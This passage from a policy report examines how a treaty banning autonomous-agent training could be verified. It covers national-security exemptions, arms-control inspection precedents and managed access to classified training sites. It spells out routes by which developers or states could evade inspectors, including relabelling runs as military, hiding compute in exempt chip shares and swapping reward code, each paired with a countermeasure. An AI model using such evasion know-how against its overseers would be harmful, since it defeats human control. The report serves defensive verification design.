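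An international agreement cannot rely only on cleared officials from the inspected country. A rival state could not tell whether an American report was honest, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese official's word that a Chinese laboratory had complied. Better clearance procedures would not change that. Allies might trust a cleared American team if some of their own officials could join it under existing security agreements. A rival would want its own inspectors to see some of the evidence, but if the training recipe and the weights were both under export control, compute totals would be the only evidence it could count on seeing without a licence.

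## Whether the government's own agent programs are covered

A clearance or an export licence helps an inspector only if the rule applies to the program she wants to examine. Many AI rules contain a national-security exemption, which excludes military, intelligence or similar programs. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both have one. The United States governs its security agencies' AI under separate rules, some of them secret. If a ban on autonomous agents had a similar exemption, it would bind commercial products but leave the armed forces free to train the same kind of agent.

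### How to read a law for an exemption

The exemption is usually in the article on scope, near the beginning, but it can also be in the definitions or in the national law that puts a treaty into effect. The reader then has to work out how closely a program must be tied to security to qualify, how the exemption treats work with both military and civilian purposes, and who decides whether a program qualifies.

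Some clauses exempt a program from a law entirely, while others only let its owner withhold information. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, has both kinds. According to the copy on Springlex (2024), the Act does not apply to products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, and a separate paragraph protects certain security information from disclosure. A product that relies only on that separate paragraph must still meet the Act's requirements, so an inspector can ask for other evidence. If a product is exempt, it has no requirements under the Act for an inspector to check.

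The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems that a public body or company sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. According to *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act still covers a system offered for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that someone later uses for civilian purposes, even temporarily. But if an army modifies a civilian system and uses it, the Act does not apply to that use.

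The military exemption in Article 2 of the EU AI Act refers only to AI systems, while the research exemptions refer to both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public therefore probably keeps its duties for that model even if an army builds an exempt agent on it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An internal training run may therefore fall outside most of the Act until the model is released, whoever the customer is.

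Lawyers will still argue over what counts as national security. An agent that watches a border for smugglers and foreign spies serves both public security, which the Act covers, and national security, which it excludes. Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, describes the two as hard to separate in practice and the exclusion as inconsistent with earlier EU case law. A future court ruling could therefore narrow the exclusion.

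The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote a broader exemption into its AI convention. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though those activities must still respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. "Related to" covers far more work than the EU's "exclusively for", and the article names no one other than the state to judge whether an activity qualifies. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention altogether.

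In its explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, the Council of Europe (2024) reads Article 3(2) more narrowly, so that a dual-use system stays covered to the extent that its owner intends it for purposes unrelated to national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls the clause a "blanket exemption". That overstates the text, but it may prove accurate in practice if no one can challenge the state's judgement. The EU's accession to the convention would not close the gap because, according to the accession proposal on EU Monitor, the AI Act also excludes national security.

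### Separate rules for American security agencies

The United States has no general AI inspection law, so whether government programs are covered depends on separate sets of rules. The main White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, memorandum M-25-21, does not cover national security systems. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition of these as information systems "operated by or on behalf of the federal government" for intelligence, code-breaking, military command or weapons. The statute also includes systems that always run under the procedures for classified information, and excludes routine ones such as payroll. Because of the words "on behalf of", a contractor's data centre can qualify.

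The current directive for these systems is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy for AI in national security systems. The policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date. Outsiders cannot tell whether the annex restricts autonomous agents, permits them or does not address them.

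The memorandum requires the agencies' AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable for using it lawfully. However, the agencies write the testing methods themselves, and parts of those methods may be classified. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's directive and its guidance, which included a public list of forbidden uses. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration's June directives as a turn towards caution. That seems a fair description of how the government wants to look after powerful models, but neither directive gives outside inspectors a role.

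### Two arms-control precedents

The United States has previously accepted international weapons inspectors while keeping a right to exclude them. Its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since January 2009, gives the agency more information about American nuclear activities and access to more places. Countries without nuclear weapons accept such protocols for all their nuclear work. The American version excludes access to activities "with direct national security significance" or to associated places and information, and the United States alone decides what qualifies.

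Agencies appear to apply this exclusion mainly when they decide what to leave out of the US declaration, before any inspector asks for access. In 2008 the Defense Department issued an instruction on applying it. Because agencies can leave sites out of the declaration, American officials would rarely need to turn away an IAEA inspector on arrival, and there is no well-known case of their doing so.

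The second example comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host can use managed access to protect secrets during the visit, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. Congress nevertheless included a right of refusal in the 1998 law that implements the convention, which lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

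No president is known to have used this power. It has not been seriously tested, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere, though American plants have hosted many routine inspections. Critics of the law worried that other countries would copy it. A negotiator who read only the treaty would not have known the law existed.

The nuclear exclusion is easier for other countries to accept. The world already recognises the United States as a nuclear-armed state, so inspections there mainly reassured countries such as Germany and Japan that American industry would carry burdens similar to their own. They were never meant to show that the United States had no bombs. The chemical ban, by contrast, applies to everyone, so a site that a president closed to inspectors might contain what the treaty forbids. An agreement that bans autonomous agents everywhere would have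 the same weakness. One that openly lets armed forces keep them would be closer to the nuclear case, and inspections of civilian companies could still be useful.

| Rule | What escapes | Work with both purposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Covered | Regulators and courts can review the claim |
| Council of Europe convention | Activities related to national security; all national defence | Covered as far as its other purposes go | The state |
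| NSPM-11 | National security systems, which have their own policy | Depends on who runs the system and for what | The executive branch |
| US Additional Protocol | Activities of direct national security significance, with their sites and information | Escapes if access would reveal the protected part | The US government |
| US chemical weapons law | Any facility, if the president denies the request | Can escape | The president |

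### The programs that would escape

The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network, for agents that help with battle management and planning, and another for agents that do office work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since planned a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Defense One's *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (2026). These projects would clearly fall under any of the exemptions above, except perhaps the office agents, which resemble commercial products.

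Many military systems will run on commercial models. Eight AI companies agreed in May to deploy their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11. Nvidia, Google and SpaceX were among them, according to Setty's *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (2026).

Deploying a model on a secret network does not by itself make its training secret. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how agencies can keep classified files in a secure library. When an analyst asks a question, software finds the files she has permission to see and passes them to a commercial model, which uses them in its answer without any change to its weights. An inspector could use the company's commercial records to learn how it trained the model, without seeing any of the classified files.

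In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The data might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, that company staff would need clearances and that officials would first try the idea with unclassified data. The account comes from one unnamed defence official and describes a plan.

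A model trained this way could repeat what it had learned, so officials would probably classify its weights and training episodes as well as the data manifest. Security agencies might also train several separate models, each for a small group, to limit who can learn which secrets. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares data for these systems, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An Iraq specialist could ask it about agents in China. An inspector would find separate models easier to tell apart from the commercial version than one military model that everyone used.

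NSPM-11 also lets agencies build their own models where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, and says they should share the results where possible. It orders data and model exchanges that work across several closed networks. A model that one agency built for a narrow purpose could therefore reach other agencies without any contract that an outsider might notice.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are harder to sort into military and civilian. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Congress has also given the department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry,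 under a law that refers to "self-improving AI models".

Much of the Energy Department's AI work is ordinary science, but NSPM-11 directs the department to develop national security uses through the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in research. If an agreement exempted whole institutions, a model for designing batteries would escape inspection because another laboratory at the same institution maintains warheads. An exemption based on the purpose of each training run would avoid that, provided the laboratories kept separate records for exempt runs.

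### How an exemption can spread to commercial work

Suppose a company training a coding agent learns that inspectors are coming, signs a contract to supply a military version, and declares the rest of the training run exempt. The contract might also allow officials to classify some of the work. The AI Act would still cover the model if the company planned to sell it to the public, and the Council of Europe convention would cover its civilian purpose. Under the American definition, the company could argue that it now operates the system on the government's behalf.

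The inspector should check whether an existing training run has only been given a new legal label. If the compute log shows the run continuing on the same chips from the same checkpoint, with nearly the same environments, the contract has probably not changed the work. The price is another clue, since a $5 million contract is too small to account for a $500 million training run. If the army does want the existing model, the agreement could exempt only the military additions.

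Training methods can also move from secret projects into commercial products. Engineers might discover a reward that keeps agents working through very long tasks, then use it in their company's next product. Some of this transfer is deliberate policy. CSIS describes a loop in which AI helps design experiments, laboratory supercomputers run them, and the results go back into training models.

The European texts address this only partly. Recital 24 brings a military system under the AI Act once someone uses it for civilian purposes, but it doesn't cover a technique that an engineer remembers, because a technique is not a system. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, products that come out of exempt research are expected to comply with the convention "in regard to their design and development". That would cover the technique, but the passage concerns the convention's research exemption,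 and the report has no similar passage for national security.

A skill with no recorded origin can be a sign that exempt work has entered a civilian product. An early checkpoint might handle tasks of 200 steps before the data manifest shows any agentic training. The manifest might also list machine-written examples, which can carry skills from one model to another, without naming the model that wrote them. There are innocent explanations, such as a published technique or a better harness, so the inspector should ask where the starting weights and each set of generated examples came from. If the developer answers that the source is secret, the inspector at least knows that exempt work has entered the product.

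In the third route, a company runs civilian and military jobs in one data centre, and inspectors may look only at the civilian part. This requires no contract for the model and no transfer of methods. CSIS warns that placing commercial AI development beside national security work creates "grey zones" for anyone trying to interpret a cyberattack. An inspector trying to account for chips would have a similar problem.

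Even a small exempt share can hide a large training run. If a data centre with 100,000 chips reserves 10% of its time for exempt work over 90 days, that work gets 21.6 million chip-hours. At about 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, roughly 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations. The exempt work could use about 30 times that limit, which is nearly eight times what they estimate DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

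An inspector can track the share of a site's chips that is exempt. If that share grows whenever civilian work approaches a limit, or grows without a new government project to explain it, the company may be moving civilian jobs onto exempt chips. The inspector needs totals for the whole site to see this, and would probably have no other warning if an agreement let the host leave exempt chips out of those totals.

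Catching a violation may not be enough to stop it. NSPM-11 calls for contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a military unit were already using a forbidden agent, the developer might need the government's approval to withdraw it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements, and notes that agencies must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with those principles.

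A developer that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to report its customer's project to an inspector, even if the agreement required it to, because it could lose that business. According to German, Anthropic demanded assurances early in 2026 that its products would not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by barring federal agencies and contractors from doing business with the company, which then sued.

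### Whether a rival would accept the exemption

Governments defend these exemptions partly because an enemy who knows what a military agent can and cannot do can prepare for it. They also fear that an open country with independent courts and newspapers may reveal its programs honestly while a closed one hides its own. NSPM-11 accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Recital 24 of the AI Act adds a legal reason, that national security remains each member state's responsibility.

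The fear of helping an enemy justifies hiding the details of a military agent, including much of its training recipe, but not the program's existence or the number of chips it uses, which would tell an enemy much less. Unequal disclosure is a real concern, but an exemption would make it worse, because the rival would get the same exemption and the more secretive country would gain more from it. An American who suspects China of concealing military projects should therefore be reluctant to sign a treaty that permits it.

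The argument against exempting government programs is that rivals will not accept limits that bind only civilians. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed agreement would be led by the United States and China, expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects. They believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they accept drawbacks that others would not, including the risk that verification leaks sensitive information. But the argument does not depend on that belief. If China agreed to stop its companies from training autonomous agents while the Pentagon continued, China would give up a commercial product and a military advantage in return for an American promise that covered only commerce.

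This is a strong objection to exemptions in a treaty between rivals. It matters much less for a domestic law that protects consumers from unsafe products, since an army's agents are not for sale. A treaty could also exempt the content of military AI training but limit its size. Each side would declare all its chips and keep secret work below an agreed share of chip time. That share would have to be tiny to make the limit as strict as the 10^24 threshold. In the data centre described above, about a third of 1% of the chip time would reach it. Armed forces that want modern agents would be unlikely to accept so little, so the parties would probably have to choose a much higher limit and tolerate some military agents.

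The 2026 talks between the United States and China give both arguments some support. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

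Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence" in official US usage under an order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September.) If Bessent is right, the two rivals thought military AI was too important not to discuss, as the reciprocity argument would predict. But they were unwilling to put anything about it in writing, which suggests that both sides strongly want secrecy.

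Bessent's version would still not help an inspector of training runs, because it concerns how armed forces use AI. A country could train an agent to carry out a 200-step mission while requiring an officer to approve each strike, and none of the six training records would show whether an officer actually did so.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement. The agreement's announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is specifically military, and there is no treaty text yet to define the agreement's scope.

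The United States and China both belong to the G20, so negotiators will have to decide whether the independent checks apply to armed forces. Borrowing wording from the Council of Europe convention would probably make the compact easier to sign, but would let each government decide which of its own agents others may check. British negotiators could instead ask every member to declare how much computing power its exempt programs use. A government's answer would be an early sign of whether it would accept limits on its own agents.

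## How to inspect a site that holds secrets

If an agreement did cover a government's own training runs, inspectors would have to visit sites with many legitimate secrets. Weapons inspectors have long faced this problem, and the usual solution is managed access, in which the host may cover or withhold sensitive items but must show its compliance in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's Additional Protocol both have wording and time limits that an AI agreement could borrow.

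### The timetable of a challenge inspection

Requests for a challenge inspection go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical convention's inspections. A request must identify the site, the rule the host may have broken and the grounds for suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

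The next steps follow a timetable in the convention's Verification Annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The limits below apply to a site the host has never declared under the treaty.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
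| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the team to the site, where inspectors watch the exits and may sample air and soil outside the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives the team access inside the perimeter |
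| After 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team returns to base | The team submits a preliminary report |

A host that used every hour allowed would have at least five days between learning of the inspection and letting anyone in. A developer could delete its reward code in seconds, whereas a chemical plant is hard to clean even in five days. At a declared site, the host has less time because it must bring the team there within 24 hours and, at most types of declared site, grant access after a briefing of no more than three hours. An AI agreement should therefore require developers to declare their large data centres in advance.

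An AI agreement would also need to define the perimeter differently. At a chemical site, the perimeter is a line on a map, at least ten metres outside any building. A training run can be spread over several data centres, so the agreement would have to define the site as a list of computer clusters, storage systems and accounts. Watching the gates would achieve little, because an engineer could carry out the reward code and the whole environment list on a drive in her pocket. Chemical inspectors may examine goods vehicles leaving a site, but not people or their private cars.

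### What the host may hide

Once inspectors are inside a chemical site, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

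In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect national security and take account of constitutional limits on searches, but may not use either to hide a violation. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they had and whether it was enough for them to do their job, so the host cannot keep a refusal of access out of the report.

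Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host sees a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annex on confidentiality is as legally binding as the convention's main articles. It requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW can discipline staff who leak, and its director-general can lift their immunity from prosecution in serious cases, but the OPCW is not liable for the damage.

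Brazil's uranium enrichment plant at Resende shows how this kind of bargain can work. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its centrifuges, saying it wanted to protect their design, and the IAEA objected that it could not do its job. They agreed to keep the centrifuges hidden but let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and connections. The inspectors needed to know where the uranium went, and they could check this without learning how the centrifuges worked.

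### Notice and refusal in nuclear inspections

The model Additional Protocol from the IAEA (2026), first published in 1997, gives hosts less warning than the chemical convention. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' written notice with their reasons. If they are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

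The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build nuclear weapons, and can say in advance where it expects to need it. But these arrangements must not prevent inspectors from getting "credible assurance" that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities at the location. This is a better rule for an AI agreement to copy than the chemical convention's. A chemical host that makes every reasonable effort has met its duty even if the inspectors remain unsure, while the nuclear wording requires the arrangement to leave them able to reach a conclusion. (The protocol is more lenient about some places, such as research sites without nuclear material, where a host that cannot provide access need only try to satisfy the agency by other means.)

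A state can reject any inspector the IAEA proposes without giving a reason. If it doesn't object within three months, the agency treats the inspector as accepted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have 30 days to respond to each name, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. A state cannot remove inspectors from a team once it has received notice of an inspection.

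The right to refuse inspectors protects a host from spies, but the host can also use it to exclude the inspectors most likely to detect violations. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, and protested that the decision seriously harmed the agency's work. Such refusals would do even more damage in AI, where few people can tell from reward code what behaviour it encourages.

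### How often states have used these powers

IAEA inspectors use their access under the Additional Protocol more than a hundred times in a typical recent year. By contrast, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention between its entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There has been no public sign of one since.

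States have had plenty of occasions to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching air strikes. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom chose a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records their request and Russia's reply eight days later. The National (2026) reported in September that when experts demanded an inquiry into an alleged chlorine attack in Sudan, the OPCW said the clarification process was still going on.

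States are probably reluctant to request challenge inspections partly because each one begins with a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may face a retaliatory request. The evidence behind the accusation could also expose an intelligence source. States have also found alternatives, such as the special missions the OPCW has sent to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, often at the host's invitation.

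The OPCW trains for challenge inspections every year but depends on members for practical help. By May 2025, 51 countries had not named the airport or other entry point that inspectors should use. Inspectors normally serve for no more than seven years, which makes it hard to keep specialised skills, although the OPCW can now rehire some of them. In November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

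Inspectors have therefore used managed access for many years in routine nuclear work, but never in a challenge inspection, where the host is under open suspicion. If an AI agreement relied on challenge inspections, none might ever take place. It would be better to schedule regular visits to declared data centres, so that a visit doesn't imply an accusation, and keep challenge inspections in reserve.

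### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Negotiators in Geneva worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would weaken export controls. Secrecy was therefore one of several objections, and the evidence is mixed on how much it mattered.

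American drug companies had campaigned against routine visits, and the US government had its own secrets to protect. That September, The New York Times revealed secret US biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ-production plant from parts anyone could buy. But European governments with large drug industries, including Britain and Germany, were prepared to accept the protocol. Negotiators had also made good progress on the confidentiality rules, and at one point only four passages in the confidentiality article and six in its annex were still in dispute. This suggests that secrecy was a serious obstacle mainly for the United States, and that it mattered so much there because officials doubted the inspections would find anything.

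The two objections were connected, because each protection for companies and biodefence laboratories weakened the visits and made it easier to argue that the protocol could not catch a cheat. AI negotiators could create the same problem if they let hosts withhold records without requiring anything in their place.

### A procedure for a classified training site

Suppose a treaty forbids agentic reinforcement learning, and a rival state suspects a violation by a US company that trains models for the Defense Department at a classified site. Suppose also that the treaty has no national-security exemption, and that Congress has passed the exceptions to classification and export law that foreign inspectors need.

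The two sides should first agree on a narrow question, such as "Since 1 January, has any training run at this site rewarded a model for completing tasks of more than 50 steps without human approval?" A broad question like "Is the company building dangerous AI?" would let inspectors ask for everything and give the host an excuse to refuse anything. The treaty would have to count linked episodes as one task, or the company could divide a 200-step task into four 50-step tasks. It should also list the possible findings as yes, no and could not determine. Without the third option, inspectors who saw too little might feel pressure to clear the company.

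Inspectors should come from a standing list that governments approve before any dispute arises. A host could reject names when the list is drawn up, but not after receiving notice of an inspection. The treaty could also limit refusals to one in five names and require the inspectorate to replace each rejected expert with someone of similar skill. Otherwise, a host could reject every inspector who understands reinforcement learning.

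Sealing the records has to start long before the inspectors arrive. Every week during training, the developer would calculate a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with the inspectorate. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the contents if the developer mixes a random number into the file first. On the day the developer receives notice of the inspection, it would copy all six records to storage with no network connection, and both sides would put their own seals on it. The developer would also have to stop automatically deleting working copies that day. Inspectors would still have to check the sealed records against one another.

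The parties should then negotiate access item by item, and the items should be small. If three of 147 training environments contain classified material, the host should negotiate about those three and open the rest. For each item, the host could offer a full view, a view without note-taking, a view by a single inspector, or a summary, or it could withhold the item. If it restricts an item, it should have to name the official who made that decision and give the legal ground.

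The host then offers a substitute for each item it withholds, and the substitute has to help answer the agreed question. A written assurance from the host should not count. If the substitute is a sample, the inspectors should choose it, as they do with buildings at a chemical site. If ten of the 147 environments trained a model on forbidden tasks, inspectors who opened 20 at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would fall to 14%. Random sampling is therefore likely to find a program that depends on agentic training but would probably miss a small experiment. Inspectors would have to use the compute log to look for any environment that the host left off the list, because sampling cannot find it.

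Finally, the inspectors' report would list each item the host withheld, the reason given, the substitute and how much it helped. The host could comment on an entry it disagreed with but could not remove it. The other treaty members could then see whether a finding of "no" was based on all six records or on two records and a briefing.

### Which of the six records have a good substitute

The table ranks the records by how easily inspectors could tell a tool from an agent without the originals. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet tried this procedure.

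| Record | Substitute | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Compute log | Chip-hours for each run without project names, checked against electricity use | Good |
| Environment list | Step limit and permitted tools for every environment, with a full view of a random sample | Good |
| Sampled episodes | Numbers of steps and tool calls in episodes the inspectors pick, with a few edited transcripts | Good for identifying an agent; poor for finding flaws in the scoring |
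| Saved checkpoints | The host runs the inspectors' tests while they watch | Good for abilities; weak on how the model acquired them |
| Data manifest | Share of agentic data in each training stage, with spot checks | Fair |
| Reward code | The host uses the code to score transcripts that the inspectors wrote | Fair at best |

Reward code is the hardest to replace, but inspectors could learn something about it without reading it. They might write two transcripts of a model fixing the same software bug and have the code score both. In one, the model proposes a correction and stops. In the other, it works for 200 steps, tests the correction and installs it without asking anyone. If only the second earns full marks, the code rewards a model for acting alone.

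A dishonest host could swap in a harmless scoring program for this test. The inspectors would therefore check the program's fingerprint against the one deposited during training, then have it rescore some sealed episodes to see whether it gave the original scores. The code might still contain a condition that their transcripts never triggered, but trying more transcripts would reduce that risk.

The substitutes are also weaker when used together. If the host withholds both the reward code and the episodes, inspectors have little independent evidence for checking the step counts and test scores, which the host's own software produces. An agreement could let a host withhold either the code or the episodes, but not both.

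### Joint teams or an international inspectorate

There are two main ways to staff such inspections. In a joint team, each side sends its own nationals, cleared by their government, to inspect the other. An international inspectorate hires staff from many countries and binds them to secrecy, ideally with criminal penalties for breaches.

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s, and the IAEA inspects both countries' sites as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from serving on a challenge inspection team. The accuser may still send an observer, who can follow the inspection and make recommendations.

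The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, combines international verification with support for each country's own efforts to check on the other. A technical body would coordinate verification under a council initially run by the United States and China. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict some research into better algorithms and use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions, so inspectors would need to understand the methods that a host most wants to protect.

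Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart also suggest rerunning part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though they call this "a tall order". Such a centre would probably need joint staff, since neither government would trust the other to run it alone.

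Joint teams are easier for the inspecting country to trust, because its own people see the evidence, but they are much riskier for the host. A Chinese official who read an American company's reward code would report to a government that could use it, and no American court could punish him once he returned to Beijing. An American inspector in China would pose the same risk. A clearance from the inspector's own government does not help, because it is evidence of loyalty to that government, not to the host.

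Criminal penalties work better for inspectors from third countries, provided the treaty requires every member to make leaks a crime and lifts the inspectors' immunity in such cases. A Swiss engineer who sold a training method could then go to prison in Switzerland. Penalties would do less to deter someone whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited and promised to protect. Excluding all Americans and Chinese would also rule out a large share of the people who know how to train advanced models.

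An agreement between rivals would probably work best if it divided the inspection work. The rival's nationals could count chips, witness the sealing of records and choose the random samples, because these tasks would teach them little about training methods. Inspectors from third countries would read the sensitive records and report only the agreed findings. Close allies could use joint teams for all of these tasks.

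### What inspectors carry away in memory

The chemical model fits AI badly in one respect. A chemical plant leaves physical traces in its soil, waste water and equipment, and a laboratory can test a sample for a banned substance without learning how the plant makes its legal products. Inspectors can collect samples outside the fence while the two sides argue about access. A data centre's only comparable traces are its heat and its electricity records. Inspectors can tell from the electricity records roughly how much computing took place, but not what it was for.

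Saved checkpoints are the closest equivalent to a chemical sample, because training leaves its effects in the weights. But a host could hand over a checkpoint from a different, permitted run, and testing even a genuine checkpoint has the same limits as testing any finished model. An inspector therefore still needs the reward code, the manifest and the episodes, and has to understand them.

An inspector cannot forget what she has understood. Chemical inspectors also learn commercial secrets, but a chemical process is probably harder to reproduce from memory than a training method. Hurel and colleagues list "capability reconstruction" and "access persistence" as risks when outsiders evaluate AI systems, and they treat the first as separate from theft of the model. A developer can close an inspector's account on the last day, but the rule against keeping irrelevant material can only cover her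 notes, not what she remembers.

Punishing leaks would be difficult because they would be hard to prove. If a Chinese laboratory adopted an American technique a year after an inspection, the laboratory might have learned it from the inspector, from a former employee or through its own research. The agreement should therefore limit what each inspector learns. One inspector could read the reward code and another the data manifest, so that neither would know the whole recipe. To check the records against each other, the two would need permission to exchange specific facts, such as dates, step limits and scores.

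An agreement could also bar inspectors from working for AI developers for a time after they leave the inspectorate. The ban would not have to be very long. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, it will fall to an eighth in two years and to less than a hundredth in five. By then most of the refinements an inspector remembered would be out of date, although an exceptional discovery could stay valuable for longer. The inspectorate would have to pay former inspectors during the ban, or few good engineers would apply.

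The host can reduce the risk further by redacting files before showing them to inspectors. An inspector needs to know that the code penalizes a model for stopping to ask for help, but not the size of the penalty or how the company keeps training stable over a very long task. The host could black out those details under managed access, and the inspectors could ask to see a few randomly chosen redacted lines to check that it had hidden nothing else.

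## How to check a training run without revealing its method

Inspectors still see parts of a secret training recipe even when its files are redacted and divided among them. A machine could instead check the recipe and report to the inspectors only whether it breaks the rule. Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design to the inspector.

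### Checking a warhead without seeing it

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. A typical design puts a radiation detector and a small computer in a sealed box. The detector measures a closed container, the computer checks whether the plutonium inside exceeds an agreed mass, and a green or red light shows the result. The detailed measurements stay in the box, because a specialist could work out part of a warhead's design from them.

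Both countries have to trust the box, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to make sure they can. The host worries that the inspectors have hidden a transmitter or extra memory in it, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green for any object. The two sides can build several identical boxes and pick some at random to take apart, but a host would not let inspectors dismantle a box that had already measured a real warhead, since it might have stored the measurements.

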